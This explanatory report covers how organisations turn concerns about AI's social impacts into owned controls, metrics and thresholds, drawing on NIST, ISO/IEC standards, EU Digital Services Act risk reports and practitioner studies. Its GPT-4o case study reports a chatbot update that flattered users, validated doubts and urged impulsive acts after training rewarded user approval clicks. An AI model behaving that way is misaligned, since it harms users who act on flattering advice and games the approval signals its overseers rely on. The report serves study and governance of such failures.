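# Turning concerns about AI's effects on society into owned controls and monitored metrics

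## From a voiced concern to a working control

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems often discuss how those systems might affect other people, such as customers, job applicants, schoolchildren and voters. These discussions usually start from a concern, meaning a worry about an AI system's effect on people or society, as someone first voices it. Organisations can use established methods to turn a concern into something they can operate. Staff rewrite the worry as a claim about what the system does and to whom. They choose a measure that should prevent or limit the harm and put a named person in charge of it. They also agree on a number for judging whether the measure works, and on what they will do if it doesn't. Many discussions of AI's effects stop well before the last of these steps. The methods come mostly from corporate risk management and from impact assessment,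 which governments applied to projects such as dams and roads long before anyone applied it to software.

A hypothetical company is about to release a chatbot that gives advice on money, health, work and relationships. At the last review meeting before release, a reviewer says people will depend on it and it will tell them what they want to hear. Everyone agrees this is a fair point, and the minutes record that the team discussed dependence and flattery and will keep both under review.

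Nobody leaves that meeting with a task, so a colleague who reads the minutes six months later cannot tell whether anyone did anything. The table shows what the company would have if it had worked through just one worry, that the chatbot will tell people what they want to hear. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. The figures are illustrative.

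| Element | The concern about flattery, worked out |
|---|---|
| Impact statement | When a user is enthusiastic about a plan with a serious flaw, the chatbot praises the plan and leaves out the flaw. Users who act on the reply can lose money or damage their health. Test replies that omit a known flaw would show the problem. |
| Control | Before each new version goes out, staff run 400 test conversations, each built around a plan with a known flaw. A version that fails does not go out. |
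| Owner | The head of model behaviour, who can block a release |
| Metric | The share of the 400 replies that endorse the plan without naming the flaw |
| Threshold | More than 5 per cent, which is more than 20 replies |
| Response | The owner holds the release, the team changes the model or its instructions, and staff run the test again |

Any line in the table could be wrong. Five per cent may be far too lenient, and conversations that staff wrote may not resemble real users' conversations. But a colleague can dispute a specific line, and can check later whether the test ran and what the owner did about the result. The worry about dependence needs its own entry because it concerns a different behaviour, and the evidence for it would come from how people use the chatbot over months, which a test before release cannot show.

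### What the terms mean

An impact is a change, good or bad, for individuals, groups or society that an AI system causes or contributes to. It happens whether or not anyone has mentioned it. A concern is somebody's statement that there may be an impact, and it may be wrong. An impact statement is a concern rewritten to specify which system behaviour affects whom, how, and what would show it. Once the reviewer's remark is in that form, the company can find out whether it is true.

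A control is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs an impact, and someone must be able to check that it is working. Many of the safeguards that organisations list don't meet this last condition. For example, a commitment to user wellbeing is not a control, because no check could show that it had failed. A written policy becomes a control when someone can check whether staff follow it. The control in the table is also a launch gate, a check that a system must pass before release.

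The owner is the named person who is responsible for a control or metric and has the authority to act on it. An analyst who monitors the sycophancy figures but cannot delay a release is not an owner, and neither is a committee. The company maintains a register, a list that links each impact statement to its control, owner, metric, threshold and status.

A metric is a measurement defined exactly enough that two people would get the same number. In the chatbot test, this means that two graders must agree on what counts as naming the flaw. An indicator is a metric that an organisation chooses to represent an impact and tracks over time. It often has to be a proxy, a measurable substitute for something people care about but cannot measure directly. The company cares about users who make worse decisions, but it cannot see those decisions, so it counts replies that leave out a flaw. A baseline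 is the value used for comparison with later values, such as the 9 per cent that the previous version of the chatbot scored. A threshold is a value, such as 5 per cent, at which a stated action must follow.

More than one organisation may be involved. If a bank puts the chatbot into its own app, the company is the provider, which supplies the AI system, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it in its own work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) that the two may measure risk differently, that the provider may not disclose its methods, and that deployers may not recognise that their own uses carry risks the provider never considered. For example, the bank would learn little about mortgage customers from a test built around general life advice.

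An impact assessment is a formal, documented process in which an organisation considers the impacts of an AI system. This definition follows the final draft of *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An organisation could meet this definition by considering impacts without putting any control in place. The draft does include measures to address harms, under the last of nine headings for the written assessment. But the responsibilities it lists are for running the assessment: setting its scope, finding resources, talking to interested parties, reporting results and arranging approval. An organisation has to decide separately who will answer for a control after release.

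### Impact on people and risk to the organisation

The word "risk" causes a lot of confusion here because people use it in two senses. NIST defines risk as a composite of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be, a definition adapted from the general risk management standard ISO 31000. NIST counts consequences for individuals, communities, society and the planet as well as for organisations, so possible harm to a chatbot user is already a risk under its definition. Many company risk registers cover only risks to the organisation, meaning the possibility that an event will damage its own finances, operations, legal position or reputation.

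The harm to users can be far larger than the company's cost. Suppose a chatbot has two million users, and in one year 1 per cent of them, 20,000 people, follow flattering advice and lose $200 each, or $4 million in total. Most of them either never connect the loss with the chatbot or blame themselves. If one in a thousand complains, and the company pays each of those 20 people $500, its cost is $10,000, or one four-hundredth of the harm.

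In this example the gap arises because the losses are small, scattered and hard to trace. Other causes can widen it. Some of the people harmed may never deal with the company, such as the spouse or business partner of a user who acted on bad advice. NIST notes more generally that affected people do not necessarily interact with the system. Harm may also take years to appear. Flattery may even be profitable. If users like agreeable replies and come back for more, the behaviour that hurts them raises the company's income and looks like a success in its accounts.

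A problem can also hurt the company much more than it hurts society. If the chatbot insults a well-known journalist and the screenshot spreads, the company may face a week of terrible publicity while hardly anyone else is harmed. A company that ranks concerns by risk to itself would fix the insult first.

The distinction also changes what counts as dealing with a problem. NIST lists four responses to a risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. Transferring a risk, through insurance or a clause in the terms of service, can bring the company's risk close to zero without reducing the risk to users. As for acceptance, NIST describes risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives", but it also observes that residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, directly affects end users and communities. A company that accepts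 the residual risk of a sycophantic chatbot is largely accepting it on behalf of other people.

It still makes sense to bring impacts into the ordinary risk process, because senior managers allocate money there. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft guide for NIST, recommends using technology risk registers as input to an organisation-wide risk profile. In the bulletin announcing the draft, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), NIST describes the aim as stating risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with non-technical risks. A concern left out of that comparison may never get a budget. However, in financial terms the flattery problem enters the comparison at $10,000, and the $4 million is left out. Mission terms might capture more of it, at least in an organisation whose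 mission is the welfare of the people affected, such as a public welfare agency.

ISO and IEC handle this by keeping two assessments and connecting them. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes how an organisation can identify the foreseeable impacts on individuals and societies and then include them in its overall risk assessment. Their AI management standard also keeps the two assessments separate. NIST's comparison of its own framework with the final draft of that standard lists AI risk assessment and AI system impact assessment as separate clauses, with a further item for societal impacts. This arrangement seems better because managers see both figures, so if they act on the smaller one, they do so knowingly.

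### Where the practice comes from

Environmental impact assessment is the oldest direct predecessor of today's AI assessments. The US National Environmental Policy Act, which became law on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before taking any major action likely to affect the environment significantly. AI assessments take two features from it: the body that wants to act writes the assessment, and it does so before acting. They also share a weakness. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* that the act prescribes a process but not a result, so an agency that had properly described the environmental damage could still go ahead with the action.

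Human rights impact assessment shifted the focus to the people affected. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011 called on companies to identify and address the harm their business does to people's rights, and made clear that this goes beyond managing risks to the company itself. The distinction between impact and organisational risk owes much to that idea.

In 2018 Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed algorithmic impact assessments for public agencies. An agency would assess an automated decision system before using it, and outside researchers and the affected public could examine and challenge it. Canada's federal government introduced a compulsory questionnaire under the same name the following year. ISO/IEC group AI assessment with environmental, human rights and privacy impact assessments.

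Turning a concern about society into a working control combines impact assessment with corporate risk management. Impact assessors asked who gets hurt, but their work often ended with a document. Risk managers were used to assigning tasks and following them up, though mainly to protect the organisation. Their field supplied most of the methods: the register, the owner, the tolerance set in advance and the periodic review.

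### Three reference documents

Organisations that do this work for AI tend to rely on three texts with different purposes. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance that groups the work of managing AI risk under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, culture and responsibilities; "map" covers the setting in which people will use the system and whom it could affect; "measure" covers testing and tracking; and "manage" covers deciding what to do about the results and doing it. In the chatbot company, the reviewer's remark is an input to mapping, the 400 conversations are measurement, holding the release is management, and the owner's power to hold it comes from governance. NIST states that the actions under these functions are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order.

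NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to a notice on the web edition, the White House used its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to instruct NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. An organisation that takes its list of possible social effects from the framework should therefore check which edition it is using, and probably shouldn't rely on that list alone.

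ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs its AI work. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) page describes it as a way to manage AI across an organisation through a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, without going into the details of specific applications. The standard is relevant to whether the chatbot company has a working process for impact assessment, but it leaves the company to decide how the chatbot should respond to a user who is enthusiastic about a bad plan.

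ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, focuses more closely on individual AI systems. It explains how organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI can carry out and document an impact assessment. ISO (2025) recommends assessing throughout a system's life, from design to monitoring after release, and updating the assessment as needed. The standard is advisory, though some laws now impose related duties.

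The company still has to judge whether 5 per cent is the right threshold for its chatbot, because NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance and calls for human judgement in choosing both the metrics and their precise threshold values. NIST also warns that using the framework will not by itself produce the accountability, culture and incentives that effective risk management needs. In 2023 it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

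## Why impact discussions often change nothing

Nobody seems to have counted the concerns that people raise inside companies, or how many of them lead to a control. The evidence that many do not comes from one company's account of its own mistake, the risk reports that large online platforms must publish in Europe, and research with people who do this work. This evidence shows in some detail where concerns stall.

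### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. By Sunday staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

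OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release approval process, and no test in that process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI therefore had no reliable way to catch the problem before launch.

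The behaviour came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring replies become more likely. For this update, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this signal can reward flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

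Before launch, the model did well on fixed sets of test conversations. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. But some experienced staff who spent time talking to the model worried about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

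OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor basis for that decision because it counted thumbs-up clicks, stated preferences and usage, all of which flattery can raise. Clicks of the same kind had also helped to train the model. The testers had no measurements of their own to compare with the A/B results.

Hindsight makes OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers look easier than it was. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel that a new model is slightly off. If they feel this about most models, and most turn out fine, overruling them was not obviously careless. A company could learn how often such doubts are right by recording them and checking them after each release.

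### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In the May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add an optional early-testing phase for some releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and publish known limitations even for small updates. The company gave no dates and named nobody as responsible.

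OpenAI kept the first promise within about three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model on 7 August, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less prevalent for free users and 75 per cent less for paying users. OpenAI had also started using sycophancy scores as a reward signal in training, to reduce a behaviour it had not tested for in April.

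Emotional reliance took longer. In August, OpenAI described it as hard to measure and said it was asking clinicians to comment on its definitions. On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) added it to the standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 750,000 people among 500 million weekly users.

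The promise to block launches is harder to verify. GPT-5.1 came out on 12 November 2025 in two versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that both did slightly worse than their immediate predecessors on the emotional reliance tests. With real users, one version improved and the other seemed to get worse, though the evidence for the decline was statistically weak. OpenAI released both and said it was investigating.

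Something similar happened in August 2026 with a new model for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) includes tests in which a simulated user puts the model under pressure over a long conversation. In the self-harm tests, the share of unacceptable replies tripled, from 3.3 per cent for the previous model to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI designed these conversations to be difficult, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, and it saw no increase in undesirable replies in trials with real users. It released the model and said it would look into why the two results differed.

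This looks a bit like April 2025, with a warning from one kind of test, reassuring results from live users, and a launch. But this time OpenAI published the warning as a number, and in the live trials it checked for the harmful replies themselves, not just for signs that users were happy. Releasing the model may well have been right, but an outsider can't judge because OpenAI did not say with either set of results what score would have stopped the release.

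OpenAI did disclose these worse scores, which fits its promise to publish known limitations. Its other promises are hard to trace, since test scores reveal little about how much weight anyone gave to a tester's doubts. OpenAI may still be running the sycophancy test, but readers of these documents can't easily follow the figure it began publishing in 2025. Sycophancy has no heading in the August 2026 document, or among the safety, health and alignment headings of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

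### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides a wider sample than one company's mistake. Each year, online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to fundamental rights, elections or children. They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks and publish reports on the work. AI is central to many of these risks because algorithms recommend posts to users and remove posts that break the rules. These companies have a legal duty to turn concerns into working measures, and outsiders can check how much of that process their reports show.

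The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) covers the first published round of risk assessments, which 19 services released in late 2024. The institute called the reports an important step towards transparency, since major platforms had never assessed and reported on such risks in the EU. But it found few specific metrics and little information on whether the companies' measures worked. For example, YouTube considered whether its design could contribute to behavioural addiction in children, but cited screen-time limits and similar tools without showing that they reduce the risk.

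TikTok also cited a screen-time tool, but neither its assessment nor the accompanying audit considered whether the tool worked. Documents from US litigation show that TikTok's own teams believed time-management tools would do little about harmful or problematic use by minors, and the assessment left this out.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague, has followed the reports for longer. Its *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, from March 2026, focuses on fundamental rights and covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube over the three rounds from 2023 to 2025. Each platform's report is more than 100 pages long. The platforms generally list their risk categories and severity criteria, which ECNL counts as good practice, but they don't explain what level of risk they would accept or what metrics they used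 to rate each risk.

When the reports do contain numbers, they often can't support the conclusion. X described its measures as "robust and proactive" and gave one set of figures, for a label that limits how far a post can spread. Users appealed about 2 per cent of these labels and won 1 per cent of those appeals, which X took to mean that the labels were roughly 99 per cent accurate. But the 99 per cent is the share of appeals that failed. It doesn't count wrong labels that users didn't appeal, or posts that X should have restricted but missed.

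TikTok pointed to its proactive removals as a sign that its moderation works. ECNL objects that a count of removals means little without an estimate of how much illegal content there was, how much of it TikTok missed, and how many of its removals were mistakes. A high count could mean that moderators are catching nearly all the illegal content or that there is a lot of it on the platform.

Both companies published more useful figures in separate transparency reports. In the first half of 2025, YouTube received 483,750 complaints about moderation decisions and reversed 247,357, just over half. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after more than 3 million complaints, or 43 per cent by ECNL's calculation, while reporting that its automated moderation was over 98 per cent accurate. These figures can all be true, because people probably appeal the decisions that look most wrong, and outsiders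 don't know how many of the disputed removals were automated. Still, so many reversals raise an obvious question about freedom of expression, and ECNL found no serious discussion of the figures in either company's risk assessment.

In *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a study of elections and public debate, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy scored the reports that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in November 2025. The five-point scale ran from "very weak" to "very strong", with "limited" in the middle. On one of the four benchmarks, whether an outsider could assess the effect of the measures, Meta scored "very weak" and the other four companies scored "weak". No company scored above "limited" on any benchmark. The platforms listed many measures but gave no baselines, no outcome indicators, and no reasons for choosing one measure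 over another. Both groups warn that the exercise could become a "compliance ritual".

These organisations campaign on digital rights and democracy, and they chose their own criteria, so the scores are partly a matter of judgement. None of the three reviews includes a reply from the companies. But the campaigners and the Georgetown institute agree about the missing metrics, and the examples are easy to check against the reports.

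Regulators have given the companies few standards to meet. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published its first overview of risks and mitigation measures in 2025. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that the Board had listed measures without considering whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective. The Board said expressly that it was not judging compliance. It also declined to call the measures best or even good practice, although the Digital Services Act asks it to report best practices. It has left open the possibility of identifying best practices in later editions.

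Companies have also built their own scales for rating the severity of risks, so a risk rated "medium" at one company may be rated differently at another. Watolla counts three levels at Snapchat, four at Pinterest, and five at LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X, and finds that Google gives no scale.

The clearest improvement so far is in presentation. Most early reports had no separate section on fundamental rights, but by the third round four of the five platforms ECNL reviewed had one, and the reports were easier to read. Liberties and its partner noticed that X had begun to acknowledge a broader range of risks than most of its peers, and that LinkedIn had considered whether its own design might make harm worse. But ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in content. It doesn't expect later rounds to be much better unless the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, specifies what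 data a report must contain, and it wants the Commission to do so.

### What practitioners report

Research with the people who were in the meetings is the best source on what happened there, because the published documents that came out of them can't show it. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of practitioners from 2019 to August 2025. They searched computer science databases and journals in other fields, followed citations in both directions, and read every paper without help from generative AI. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they reviewed.

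Studies of practitioners show a good deal of progress. In the early studies, many developers had never tested a system for unfair treatment of different groups, and some found bias only by accident. Staff at some companies said they had orders to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" and not to go looking for problems. Since 2023, far more practitioners have described established procedures, specialist jobs and tools they use routinely. Some have documentation targets in their performance reviews. In one study, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they felt that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

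The obstacles have lasted, however. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development, and the complaint appears in studies from the earliest to the latest. More than 120 also describe a lack of expertise, even among people whose job this is. In over 100, practitioners or researchers say the available guidelines and tools are too abstract for the product at hand. A survey of more than 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe found that companies struggled to apply published guidelines because these didn't correspond to any particular stage of building a system.

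Staff say the product team sets the schedule, so fairness evaluations have to fit into whatever time is left and end up superficial. They also say managers push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some companies have set up review boards, but these remain fairly rare, and many lack clear authority, resources or a place in the normal development process. People who see these problems may choose a different job, and many who stay report burnout.

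Companies may also benefit from a discussion that changes nothing. Deng and colleagues draw on Edelman's legal research on how US employers responded to anti-discrimination law, and Waldman's on privacy. When a legal duty is vague, a company can set up committees, policies and paperwork, and courts may accept these as evidence of diligence even if its conduct stays the same. The reviewers suspect that this is starting to happen with AI. If so, the minutes of a meeting are useful to the company even if nothing changes, and managers have less reason to ask what the meeting led to.

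These numbers count papers that mention a problem, so they don't measure how many companies have it. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two studies ran a controlled experiment, so the review gives much stronger evidence about what practitioners say gets in their way than about which remedies work. Only nine studies included participants from Asia. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, and the reviewers don't know how well the findings apply to generative AI or to companies such as OpenAI. The findings do seem to apply in one such case, the GPT-4o account.

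### Where the process breaks

Across this material, a concern tends to stop in one of five places. Each leaves signs readers can look for in meeting minutes, plans and published reports.

| Break point | How it shows in documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No owner | "The team" or "we" will act, or there is a list of departments where a name should be | Deng and colleagues found practitioners unclear about who was responsible for documentation |
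| No metric | A rating or an adjective has no number behind it, or the number counts activity | TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights "medium" without showing how, according to ECNL |
| No power to block | Results "inform" decisions, and a promise to investigate follows a bad one | Before May 2025 OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches |
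| No data | The metric has a name but no values, or the values cover only a small part of the problem | A company wants to check a service for bias, but a different company holds the personal data it needs, a situation Deng and colleagues describe |
| No date | "Going forward", "soon" or "under review" | In May 2025 OpenAI said it was working "quickly" on better tests, without a deadline |

Lacking a metric and lacking data need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse. A team that hasn't decided what to count can start fixing that in an afternoon. If it knows what to count but another company has the records, it may need a contract, a change to the product or a proxy measure.

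A team that fixes one break may still be stopped by the next. OpenAI had no sycophancy test for its April 2025 update. It did have tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. Even if the update had scored badly on a sycophancy test, people might only have weighed that score against signs that users were happy. OpenAI's promise to treat behaviour as a reason to block a launch was therefore at least as important as the new test.

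Several of the breaks happen because harm takes more money and work to measure than popularity. A company gets figures on usage and clicks almost automatically, because it needs them to run the business. But someone has to propose, fund and build a test for flattery, and then defend it when it delays a launch. The test uses up the product team's budget and time, while most of the benefit goes to users who will never hear about it.

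The signs in the table are more reliable in internal records than in public ones. Companies rarely name staff in published reports, so a missing name there proves little. If the internal action list doesn't name an owner either, the action probably doesn't have one.

### Discussions that lead to no control

Some people would say that this undervalues talking. Someone has to recognise a problem before anyone can assign it, and a meeting can change how a designer thinks about a feature months later, though no register would record it. Deng and colleagues give this view some support. They report that practitioners learn much of this work from mentors and colleagues, and that people using a Google design guide said it helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked.

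The GPT-4o case also offers a little support. OpenAI had sycophancy scores for a new model about three months after its postmortem. The earlier discussions and research probably helped, though the company doesn't say so. The useful warning before the launch came from people who could only say that something felt wrong. A company that ignored any concern that lacked a metric would have missed that warning. OpenAI released the update partly because of a good metric for the wrong thing, user approval.

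A discussion can also rightly end in a decision to do nothing. The concern may be mistaken, or the harm may be too small to justify a control. If every concern led to a control, people would spend their time maintaining unnecessary controls and might become reluctant to raise concerns.

Research on practitioners shows the clearest improvement in awareness, but complaints about low priority and lack of support have continued. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that discussion eventually leads to action, though the studies can't rule out that things would be worse without the discussion. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy for some time, but this did not stop the April release.

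It makes sense, then, to keep the open-ended discussion but be strict about how it ends. If the group decides against a control, the minutes can record the decision, the reason for it, and what evidence would reopen the question. This takes a few lines, and it lets a later reader challenge the reason and check whether that evidence has appeared.

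## Writing concerns as impact statements and ranking them

The hypothetical chatbot company discussed flattery and dependence at its last review before release. By then the team had built the features that might cause both problems, and it had a launch date to meet. During design, the same discussion could have changed what the chatbot remembers about users, or how it responds when someone returns for the tenth time in a day. But some problems are hard to see that early. Watkins, Moss and colleagues point out in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that different impacts become apparent at different times, and that assessors working before release depend on existing information such as earlier uses and test results. It makes sense to hold at least two discussions, one when the team decides what the system is for and another when it has test results and can still change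 the design.

ISO/IEC leave the schedule to each organisation. In the final draft of their guidance, dated January 2025 (the published standard may differ in detail), they recommend deciding in advance when to assess, how thoroughly, and when an old assessment can be reused. They also recommend setting the scope, which can be the whole system or one component that people use directly. If the company adds a memory feature to its chatbot, it could assess only that feature. But ISO/IEC warn that changing one component can alter the impact of the whole system. For example, the chatbot may flatter users more convincingly if it remembers what they hope to hear.

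### Triage

A full assessment can take several people several days, and a company with dozens of AI tools can't do that for all of them. ISO/IEC suggest a triage step, in which staff complete a shorter version of the assessment to find out whether the system needs the full one. An organisation that assesses only "high-risk" systems should write down what it counts as high-risk. The draft defines a "sensitive use" as one that can have a significant adverse impact on individuals, groups or societies. That definition doesn't settle what is significant, so the organisation needs its own test. The chatbot company could use four questions:

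- Could a bad output cost someone their health, home, job, liberty or savings?
- Will children or people in a crisis use the system?
- Does it affect people who did not choose to use it and cannot easily object?
- Will it reach so many people that a small harm to each adds up to a large one?

One "yes" means a full assessment. The chatbot gets at least three, while a tool that allocates the company's meeting rooms probably gets none.

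Canada's federal questionnaire instead scores the answers, including one on whether a decision's impacts are reversible, and uses the total to place a system in a risk tier. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, report a criticism from Canadian researchers that scored yes/no answers are a shallow form of accountability, because the agency doesn't have to explain how the system works or what evidence it used. The four questions above have the same weakness if nobody checks the answers. A mistaken "no" is the more serious error because it ends the scrutiny, while a mistaken "yes" only wastes a few days. The team should therefore write a sentence of reasoning beside each "no", and someone outside the team should recheck a sample.

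### Who takes part

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) recruited four to seven people for each workshop in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. Earlier research suggested that smaller groups think less broadly and that people in larger ones spend too long waiting to speak. ISO/IEC list research, marketing, security, operations and legal staff, as well as labour representatives, among the possible contributors. Someone who handles complaints is also worth inviting, because they have heard from users for whom things went wrong.

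Most of these people work for the company. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how US states govern AI, uses the term "standing gap" for the difference between the groups a policy document names and the people who helped to write it. A company can check for this gap by comparing the groups in its impact statements with the meeting's attendance list. For example, the chatbot statements will probably mention people who live alone and people in debt, but the meeting may have consisted of six well-paid employees.

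The best remedy is to pay a few affected people to attend and let them dispute the statements before they are final. Metcalf and colleagues argue that people who live with a system are often the leading experts on its harms, and that organisations should acknowledge and pay for that expertise. If affected people can't attend, a debt adviser or counsellor who sees many such cases can describe what usually goes wrong. Complaints and support records are another source, but they leave out people who never complained.

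Imagining the absent person is the weakest option, but better than nothing. In empathy mapping, one way to do this, the group chooses somebody the system affects and writes down what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team do this for one person they could relate to and one they could not. The group may fall back on stereotypes, and the absent person can't correct them.

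The participants are there to identify harms the staff have missed, which a handful of people can do without representing all two million users. The company can estimate how common those harms are by other means. A more serious worry is that consultation makes a decision look legitimate without influencing it. Gaikwad and colleagues note that most efforts to involve the public in AI only inform or consult people. The company can at least record each objection and what it changed in response, including when it changed nothing.

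### From a remark to a statement

In an open discussion, people hold back ideas while they wait for a turn or worry about looking foolish. Govers and colleagues compared a blank canvas with two structured methods, empathy mapping and the futures wheel. A team using the wheel imagines that the system has become commonplace, asks what happens next, and then asks the same question about each answer, working outwards through three rings. The structured methods gave clearly better results than the blank canvas, though only two groups used the latter.

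The group can then fill in six fields for each concern. The table shows the completed fields for the part of the chatbot reviewer's remark about dependence and for two concerns about other hypothetical systems.

| Field | Advice chatbot: "People will depend on it" | CV-screening tool: "It will be biased" | Water company's phone bot: "It will leave people behind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| System behaviour | Answers every personal question itself and never suggests asking anyone else | Ranks CVs with a career gap lower | Ends the call after failing twice to understand the caller |
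| Conditions | Daily use for health or relationship worries | Jobs in which a gap has no bearing on performance | A strong accent, a speech impairment or a poor line |
| People affected | Users who live alone, and the friends they stop calling | Parents, carers and people who have been ill | These callers and their households |
| Path to harm or benefit | The user asks the chatbot first, then only the chatbot. Friendships lapse, and nobody notices bad advice | The recruiter reads only the top 50 CVs, so the applicant gets no interview | The caller cannot arrange a payment plan, and late fees build up |
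| Time until it appears | Three to twelve months | The first vacancy | One or two bills |
| Observation that would prove it wrong | After six months, heavy users turn to friends and professionals as often as similar people without the chatbot | In 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap, both versions get the same average rank | In 300 test calls, callers with speech impairments arrange a plan as often as other callers |

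The last field is usually the hardest to fill in. For dependence, it has to include a comparison with similar people, because lonely people may use the chatbot more and see fewer friends for reasons unrelated to it. Metcalf and colleagues note more generally that assessing an impact often means imagining a world without the system, so nobody can observe the impact directly. Choosing a practical measure and choosing a control are separate tasks.

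The template also requires more detail than people usually give. Govers and colleagues told their participants that "mental health" was too vague for a developer to act on, and that "sycophantic relationships with the companion" was specific enough. The second phrase suggests what to change, but it doesn't specify which users are at risk or what would show the worry was mistaken.

The same fields can describe a claimed benefit. If marketing staff say the chatbot will help people who can't afford advice, they should be able to explain how, and what result would prove them wrong. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) takes a similar approach to auditing projects that promise "AI for good". Interviewers record each project's theory of change, which is its account of how the work is supposed to lead to the benefit.

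Some concerns won't fit the template. For example, a reviewer may fear that chatbots will make people less tolerant of disagreement, but not know what would disprove it. The group can keep this concern in the register as an open question, with a named person looking for evidence, rather than drop it because it doesn't fit.

### Tests of templates and AI helpers

There are many published assessment methods but far fewer tests of whether they work. One review covered 38 methods. *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab, 2024) found no consensus on what makes an assessment good.

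*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) presents a template developed over five versions with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts. The template covers the system's use, risks, mitigations, benefits and governance, and draws on the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. The researchers then completed it for a real meeting assistant and showed the report to 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts, alongside a simpler baseline report on the same product. The evaluators rated the new report as more complete and broader, and found both reports easy to use.

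This is fairly weak evidence. The evaluators read a finished report and did not fill in the template. The baseline left out benefits, which would make it look narrower. The paper describes the 8 practitioners as new participants, but their listed ages, fields and jobs match those of 8 people who helped design the template. Either the list is wrong or the practitioners were rating their own work. The study also included nobody affected by the meeting assistant, and the researchers recommend involving marginalised groups in future.

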